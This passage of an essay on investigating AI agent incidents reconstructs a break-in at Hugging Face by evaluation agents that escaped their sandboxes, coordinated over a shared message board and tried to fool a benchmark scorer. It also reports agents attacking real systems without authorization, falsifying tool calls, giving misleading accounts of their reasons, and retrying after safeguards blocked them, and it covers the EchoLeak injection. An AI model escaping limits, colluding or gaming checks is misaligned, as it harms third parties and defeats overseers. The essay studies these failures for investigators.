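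These categories are a good source of hypotheses, but they make it easy to overlook management. Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation scheme with four levels, two of which cover the organization and its supervision of staff. Their own scheme has no separate category for either. An investigator could file the database permission under "excessive tool access" and never ask who granted it or why.

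Their list of records includes more than most companies trace. Developers would keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, and put a redacted version in the incident report. The report would also include the exact model version and settings such as the temperature. For each tool, developers would record how the agent gained access and the tool's state before, during and after use. In the database run, these records would show whose credentials the agent used and which rows existed beforehand.

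Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Nobody can tell from the public accounts whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's request, or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July 2026 review, still describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

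### Reasoning written at the time

If a transcript includes the model's reasoning, it may contain the agent's stated reason for an action, written just before the action. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether reasoning text affects what a model does. They gave three open models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, one item, such as Albert Einstein, appeared in almost every normal answer.

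They then inserted a sentence into the model's own reasoning that argued against naming that item. The planted reason was either mild (pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name) or extreme (a declared hatred of humans). Finally, they asked the model why it had left the item out. Each figure below comes from 5,000 samples:

| Model | Planted reason | Lists that still had the item | Follow-up answers that admitted the reason |
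|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mild | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | Mild | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mild | 14% | 14% |

The item usually disappeared, so written reasoning can steer what a model does next rather than just describe a choice it has already made. If the database agent wrote at model call 6 that the test database was at the production address, that sentence may well have influenced the deletion. But the experiment covers only influences that appear in the text, and a model can also respond to something it never mentions.

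*Lie to Me* (2026) tests for such omissions by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the answer changes to that option, the hint counts as an influence, and a classifier checks whether the reasoning mentions it. The experiment produced 10,276 such changes. Some probably happened by chance, since models don't always repeat their answers. Still, someone who read only the second answer and its reasoning couldn't notice an unmentioned hint.

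An agent's stated reasoning can also include the real causes but give them the wrong weight. Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose files revealed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance. In 65% of runs, the model raised the alarm instead of just improving the email. Removing the ethical content from the files cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, even though ethics was not the reason the model cited most often.

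Anthropic encountered the same difficulty in a real investigation. In four incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic reported on three of the incidents in July 2026. It concluded that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as their reasoning often stated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements alone.

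In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed each tool result by itself to separate copies of the same model, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. The model could evidently recognize the signs, so the earlier steps of the run seem to have biased how it interpreted them.

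Its reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it. Investigators would therefore do well to read the actions and tool results before the model's reasons for them.

### Asking the agent afterwards

The engineers in Allspaw's postmortems could describe expectations that no log contained. An agent can answer questions too, but it has no memory of the run apart from saved text. When an investigator asks why it deleted the rows, the model receives the transcript and the question as a new input and writes an answer. Processing the same text may repeat some of the original calculations, so the answer could contain something another reader would miss, but nothing guarantees this.

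An agent's explanation of its own action is weaker evidence than a witness's memory because it is mostly an interpretation of the transcript. A witness can misremember, but can also supply a fact that nobody wrote down. If an outdated note led the agent to act and the software then removed that note from the context window, the model could not mention it and might offer a different reason that sounded just as plausible.

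When Hao and colleagues asked follow-up questions, only about 8% of answers across the three models admitted the extreme reason. The models often gave an unrelated reason instead, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. The published rates are probably a little too low. Hao and colleagues report one follow-up answer for every planted sample, which suggests that they also asked about lists that still had the item. If so, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 admitted mild reasons could be as high as 63% of the lists that changed, instead of the published 35%. Its rate for extreme reasons would rise only from 5% to 7%.

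An investigator can restore any point in an agent's run and ask it the same question many times, which is impossible with a person. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it carried out the plan, it almost never did. Describing the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read raised the rate of such admissions from 13% to 27%.

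Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another incident, answered in 75% of cases that it had authorization. When Anthropic's researchers asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not cover them. The model may have been correcting itself or agreeing with a leading question. Such answers are still useful for deciding what to test.

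### Behavior across reruns

Rerunning an agent with altered evidence tests why it acted without relying on its own explanation. Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from points in its attack on the company. Adding a registration record that showed the target was a real business only reduced the rate at which the model acted against it from 69% to 67%. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behavior depended far more on whether it had permission than on whether the target was real.

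When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, by contrast, stronger evidence that the target was real increased how often its reasoning acknowledged that it might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of reruns whether the evidence was weaker or stronger. Only an outright statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon its original route in every rerun.

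A similar test could help show whether the agent in the database run made a mistake or disregarded what it knew. The investigator would leave the outdated note unchanged and add a line identifying the database as production to a later tool result. If the deletions stop, the agent probably lacked the information. If they continue while the model's reasoning mentions production, correcting the note would not be enough.

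Anthropic also tested a reminder to stay within the task's scope. The reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The database agent received its instructions more than two hours before the deletion, so a warning in those instructions might have done little. The warning would be better placed in a confirmation step in the deletion tool.

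Investigators can also test each explanation by checking what it predicts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes bypassed a required check, against its instructions, when passing it meant fixing many errors. If the model was avoiding effort, it should bypass the check less often when there are fewer errors, and it did. If it was also trying to hide the shortcut, it should prefer a narrow review that would miss the shortcut, but it showed no such preference. The second result is weaker because the model may have misunderstood the test. Since nobody knows a model's true reasons, *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments.

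Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about reruns, which depend on how someone edits the transcript and start from whatever the agent had already done. But reruns seem to be better evidence of what an action depended on. In the Mythos 5 incident, they cast doubt on an explanation that had looked convincing based on the model's reasoning.

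### Tracing a tendency back to training

Reruns can reveal a tendency but not where it came from. On July 28, 2026, METR proposed a way to investigate the origin in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to try to do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two sets of questions in the proposal. The first is about the behavior itself, including how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

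To answer these questions, outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR also suggests ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how that part affected the model. METR expects narrower investigations to establish the basic facts first, and a full investigation to take weeks or months.

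The company that ran the database agent could keep most of the records that Ezell and colleagues ask for, but it probably couldn't carry out METR's proposal, because only the model's developer has the training data. At most, the company could send the developer its transcripts and the results of its reruns.

Even a model's developer may not find a clear explanation for its behavior. Anthropic searched for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 3% of the model's training episodes and did not become more common as training went on. The best clue came from a version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. On a test of biased reasoning scored from 1 (best) to 10, that version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

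Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model. It suspected that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. It now thinks that leaving them out probably contributed to the model's misalignment, and calls the decision a mistake due to "imperfect information". This explanation resembles one in a blameless postmortem, and on this account a decision people made partly explains the model's tendency. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

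### The agent, the component and the operator

People disagree about which of these causes to put first. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents took 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity filters. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She argues that describing such an AI as "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions behind the incident.

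This argument is strong for the database run. Without permission to delete from the production database, the agent could have done no harm there, whatever its model tended to do. Permissions are also much quicker to change than models. But the permission alone doesn't explain the deletion, because the agent would have had it in every rerun, and in some of them it deleted nothing. Some agents need permission to delete things, so it matters how their models use it. In the institute's tests, some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

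Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thinks the behavior may be hard to get rid of because it appears in models from several developers. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. METR (2026) grades incidents by how far the agent knowingly overreached and what it did to avoid detection. If Hobbhahn is right, a team that treats the agent as just another faulty component will correct the note, close the investigation and miss a tendency that will cause trouble elsewhere.

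Ordinary components can also fail the same way repeatedly, as Google's disk-erasing program would have done with any empty list. But such a program doesn't look for another route when it is blocked. Mythos 5 often did in Anthropic's limited tests, trying similar actions after a safeguard stopped it. The company with the database agent could test for this by removing the agent's production permission in a safe copy and rerunning the task. If the agent reports that it can't continue, treating it as a component is probably good enough. If it searches for another password, every company that uses the model has reason to worry.

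Putting the operator first can also go wrong, by shifting the blame from the agent to an engineer. If investigators conclude that an engineer carelessly gave the agent too much access, they have told what Allspaw calls a first story. The second story would explain why the access seemed reasonable. Perhaps both databases had always shared one account, and earlier agents had used it for months without trouble. The fix would then be separate accounts, which protect the data even when an engineer is in a hurry.

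Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that people "have to take responsibility" for agents because people create them and give them tasks. The company as a whole can accept that responsibility, so a postmortem doesn't have to blame an engineer. But Martin also suggests clearer civil liability, which could bring back some of the fear that blameless reviews are supposed to remove. If a postmortem can become evidence in a lawsuit, the company's lawyers may want it to be vague rather than frank.

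To describe the agent's part in the deletion, the postmortem of the database run could report how often the model requested it in reruns with each address. Those results would not establish that the agent "believed" it was cleaning the test database, and Anthropic had to withdraw a claim of that kind.

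## One incident reconstructed from three sets of records: Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Three groups of investigators reconstructed the incident, and each had records the others lacked.

### The incident

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified software vulnerability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from other agents. But all the agents could install software from a shared package repository called Artifactory, and they discovered that they could leave each other messages there.

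Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through Artifactory, found publicly exposed credentials of Hugging Face users, and got into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that the agents were its own, and announced this the next day.

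### What each investigator had

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents worked from an outside computer they had taken over, and Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the attack. The company then matched these logs with records from its own servers. In late July it published a longer technical timeline, which Willison (2026) calls extremely detailed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters.

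OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, based on records of its research infrastructure and on earlier training and evaluation runs. On the same day, it allowed METR to publish *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for about six days with transcripts of the agents' runs and a copy of the message board.

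| Investigator | Records | What they established |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents' logs from the outside computer, and its own server logs | About 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, and which data the agents reached |
| OpenAI | Infrastructure records, training and evaluation runs, its own staff | Events from April to July 20, the two models involved, and a rise in similar behavior during training |
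| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the board | About 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack, how they cooperated, and the reasons they gave |

Not all of the 17,600 actions were aimed at Hugging Face. According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 4,914 of them, or 28%, took place on July 9 and 10, before the agents had extracted anything from Hugging Face's servers. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions.

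No trace identifier connected Hugging Face's records to OpenAI's. Ordinary tracing would probably not have helped, because an intruder has no reason to pass on a trace context. The companies connected the records through clues the agents had left behind. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation. Making the connection took one day once the companies compared their findings, but three days earlier OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data.

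### Where the accounts agree

METR had to estimate when the agents did things, while OpenAI's timeline gives times to the minute. For three main steps of the attack, the two are close:

| Event | OpenAI (UTC) | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | July 10, 09:41 | About 09:40 |
| A Hugging Face server first returns internal data | July 11, 04:38 | About 04:40 |
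| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | July 11, 16:07 | About 16:00 |

This is encouraging, although the accounts are not fully independent, because METR took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. OpenAI and METR give different times for the start of the message board, but they can both be right. OpenAI puts the first entry at 16:01 on July 8, and METR puts the first message at about 23:00. METR writes that the agent that started the board spent seven hours testing it before leaving a message for anyone.

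The number of credentials is harder to reconcile. OpenAI reports that the agent found 14 valid credentials at 09:41, while METR describes the same agent finding two. METR may have counted only the first ones the agent tested, or one of its AI analysts may have made a mistake.

The accounts also differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI also writes that they tried to find or steal them. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so they could fool it. METR had an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analyst found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or runs for about 30.

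METR did not check these labels closely, and a model's stated reasons can mislead. The agents' earlier actions are better evidence. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, and one of them had confirmed that the method worked, so they had little need to steal answers two days later. They held back the answers they had because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Investigators could learn this from the transcripts and the board, but Hugging Face could not have learned it from the commands on its servers.

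### Estimating when each step happened

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for the individual steps. METR therefore looked for places where an agent had happened to see the current time, such as in a website's response, and estimated the times in between by counting steps.

Suppose an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with 40 steps in between. METR's method would date the tenth step to 10:05. But if a later step was a command that took 15 minutes, the other 39 steps took five minutes in total, and the tenth happened at about 10:01.

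METR tested the method by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbors. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These figures probably make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur close together and the test provides little evidence about its accuracy over long stretches without one.

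OpenAI then retrieved exact times for 20 actions. For ten, METR had used a time that the agent saw, and these were right to within seconds. METR had estimated the other ten by counting steps, and these were right to within a few minutes. This is a useful check from a separate source, but the sample is small. If 5% of all estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would include no badly wrong estimates about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

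Errors of a few minutes hardly matter when reconstructing the overall course of the attack, which lasted days. They matter more when several agents made the same discovery within minutes of each other and an investigator wants to know which agent learned it from which.

Ordinary tracing would have closed this gap. OpenAI evidently still had the exact times, since it could look up 20 of them, but it told METR that doing so for every action would take too long and use too much computing power.

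### Matching messages to agents

METR also had to find out how much of the agents' activity its transcripts covered. On its first visit, from July 29 to 31, it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found the writers of only three. OpenAI later found six, and a larger sample of its own indicated coverage of roughly 30%.

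So most of the activity was missing from a collection that OpenAI put together specifically to show the attack. METR would not have found this by reading the transcripts more carefully, since nothing in them shows how many others exist. After METR described the problem in a draft, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time OpenAI selected every ExploitGym run from July 7 to 13 whose transcript mentioned the board.

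METR repeated the test with 100 new messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the writer and the action that sent the message | 93 |
| Found the writer but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concludes that its transcripts include the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The second figure is lower because some transcripts end too early or have gaps. The sample of 100 supports both conclusions reasonably well but leaves some room for error. With 99 writers found, the first figure could plausibly be as low as 94.5%, and with 93 actions found, the second could be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

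Because the test starts from messages, it also cannot detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without writing to the board. The search that produced the larger collection would miss such an agent too if its transcript never mentioned the board. The first 285 transcripts partly make up for this, because OpenAI chose them for signs of intrusion instead.

A run identifier on every message would have made most of this searching unnecessary. The agents signed their messages with names they had made up, and METR was unsure at first whether each name always meant the same agent. METR also mistook the name of the board's most important coordinator for a phase of a project, and corrected this only on the third visit. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents then began signing messages cryptographically.

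The account alone did not identify which run had written an entry on the May and June message boards, because OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads before the July board began, but METR still had to search the transcripts for each message's writer. A separate credential for each run, logged with every entry, would have identified the run directly. Adding a trace context to requests would be less reliable, because the agents wrote many of their own requests and could leave it out, so software outside the sandbox would have to add the identifier.

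### Influence through a shared board

Timestamps and run identifiers would have shown who wrote each message and when, but not which messages changed what other agents did. By the evening of July 9, one agent noted that a list of the board's top-level entries took up 14 MB. At about four bytes per token, that is 3.5 million tokens, more than an agent could sensibly read at once. A span for fetching the list could link the agent to every message on it, but most of those links would be meaningless.

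To narrow this down, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out up to ten messages in each context window that the agent had read and acted on, and rate each from 1 to 5 by how much it had changed the agent's behavior. In some charts METR squares these ratings, so a message rated 5 counts as much as 25 messages rated 1. The ratings are a sensible way to decide what to read first, but they are only a model's opinion of how much each message influenced the agent.

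Some findings are more solid. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that went back to a single coordinating agent, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. After another agent first succeeded in getting data out of Hugging Face, a second agent repeated it and posted the result. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours and were still active, over 90% took part. Such a sudden change after one post is good evidence that the post mattered, even without knowing exactly how each agent weighed it.

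For most of the agents, METR couldn't test this by removing a message and rerunning them, because about 95% ran on the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI says its own researchers couldn't use it either. Disabling a model that had just broken into another company is easy to defend, but it also prevented the best test of what caused the agents' behavior.

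### Records the agents could affect

METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, all of them small tests as far as it could tell. But OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, but neither report explains the difference.

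The board's contents are also uncertain. METR saw agents try to change or delete messages but never saw one succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the copy in any important way, but cannot rule it out. Sandboxes also occasionally reset to an earlier state, which unintentionally erased recent steps from the transcripts. METR estimates that these resets removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

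OpenAI's agents could have interfered in the same way with any additional spans recorded inside the sandbox. Hugging Face's server logs come closest to a record the agents couldn't alter, since they would have had to falsify those logs separately. An investigator could compare the logs with the transcripts action by action, at least for the part of the attack that took place on Hugging Face's servers.

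### AI analysts and their mistakes

Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, a person reading 250 words a minute, or about 330 tokens, would need around 250 hours for one transcript and over 300,000 hours for all 1,300. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

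The analysts made mistakes that METR sometimes took a while to notice. One left out a large amount of data when it drew an early version of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive.

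METR also says it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, had biased its analysis in the agents' favor. METR saw no sign of this but doubts it would have noticed. A second model from another developer could have read a sample of the same transcripts, and METR's staff could then have checked the places where the two models disagreed. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a different developer, for its own analysis.

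Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 for a different reason. It had started with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines solved that problem and also kept stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. A company that expects to investigate an agent would do well to find out beforehand which models will process the evidence.

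Tracing would have reduced the analysts' work, though someone would still have had to read what the agents wrote. With recorded times and run identifiers, the analysts would not have needed to search for who wrote a message or estimate when an action took place. Mistakes in both tasks are hard to spot.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's report is also a postmortem, and it includes several occasions on which staff noticed something before the break-in:

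| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| July 5 | An administrator-level takeover of Artifactory, discovered after it had stopped working | OpenAI took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
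| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity, again linked to ExploitGym | OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The alert on July 19 came more than eight days after the agents first got data out of Hugging Face, and it was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is clearly true of July 11 to July 18, but the monitoring did work on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. It produced an alert, and the people who followed it up found the message board and identified the evaluation responsible.

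What they knew apparently did not reach the leaders in charge of incidents. OpenAI writes that during the response on July 5 and 6, those leaders were not aware of the board or of how much the agents' communication mattered. Staff therefore fixed the vulnerability and removed the shared credential from new workloads, but did not treat cooperation between agents as a separate problem. Agents had a new board running on July 8, the day after evaluations resumed.

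### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. It has good evidence for the first cause. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board, which fits the claim that persistence played a part.

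The description "rare" is harder to accept. The particular combination in July may have been unusual, but the tendency behind it had been growing for months. OpenAI's own report dates the first message between agents to May 12, during training, and describes training runs in which agents received a reward after breaking out of their intended limits. OpenAI's later review found that such behavior became more common during at least one run that contributed to the research model.

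OpenAI also points to the missing safeguards. It had turned off its filters against cyberattacks so that the evaluation would measure everything the models could do. In a new test, a model broke into outside systems less than a hundredth as often when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in its products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but they suggest that the set-up mattered a great deal. However, an evaluation with every safeguard switched on would no longer measure the models' full capabilities.

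### Judging it as a postmortem

By the standards in Google's workbook, the report does several things well. It has a timeline with dozens of entries in UTC, and it specifies the damage, including commands run on 41 Hugging Face servers and the copying of four private code repositories. Its analysis of causes focuses on systems and training and doesn't blame any employee. It came out 38 days after the alert, while Google's model example took less than a week. However, OpenAI had disclosed the incident within two days and presented early findings at a security conference on August 5.

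The action plan is more uneven. It covers the security of research systems, monitoring, alignment training and incident response. Its best item is a rule for alerts from the software that reads models' reasoning. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Somebody could check whether staff follow this rule, and it would have reversed the default on June 27, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Many other items describe work that OpenAI "is developing" or "strengthening", and the public version gives no owners or deadlines.

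OpenAI adds that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but staff had received an alert two weeks before the break-in. Earlier detection helps only if people respond differently, so the rule about pausing matters more than the extra day of warning.

Above all, the report lacks a second story in Allspaw's sense. It says that on-call staff advised against stopping the run on June 27 but doesn't explain why this seemed sensible to them. Perhaps they had seen agents misuse Artifactory before without harm, or lacked the authority to halt an expensive evaluation. Each reason would call for a different fix. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did include this kind of explanation.

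Critics have made much the same point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. In a second post, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with some good practical steps but finds little reflection on its decisions and safety culture. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, stress that OpenAI had missed chances to spot the activity since late May. Forlini adds that the report leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, and that the company didn't respond to a question about the omission.

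OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the report covers the technical lessons and that a separate review of how it responds to such incidents is still under way. There may also be legal reasons for separating the two. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion, and a company facing that question has little incentive to publish what its employees were thinking.

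### Scope and redaction

The terms of METR's investigation prevented it from filling this gap. OpenAI set the period, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions, nearly all of them about the agents. The investigation did not cover the events in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's response and the origin of the behavior in training, which METR's general proposal for such investigations had included. Jackson and Ford call the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

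OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR had collected over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed it to quote only 30 directly, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some figures, such as the size of the agents' budgets. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to take this on trust, although a statement from the investigators is considerably more credible than one from the company under investigation.

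METR took no payment apart from the computing credits, but it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. METR writes that these concerns affected some of its judgment calls while drafting, and that it stands by its conclusions.

In OpenAI's favor, the company let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, gave them over a thousand transcripts that it attests were unredacted, and twice invited them back when they reported that their data was incomplete. METR calls this an excellent precedent. The invitation led to a far more complete account of what the agents did, including findings that were probably uncomfortable for OpenAI to publish. The invitation did not extend to the people who saw the warning on June 27, and neither report explains why they let the run continue.
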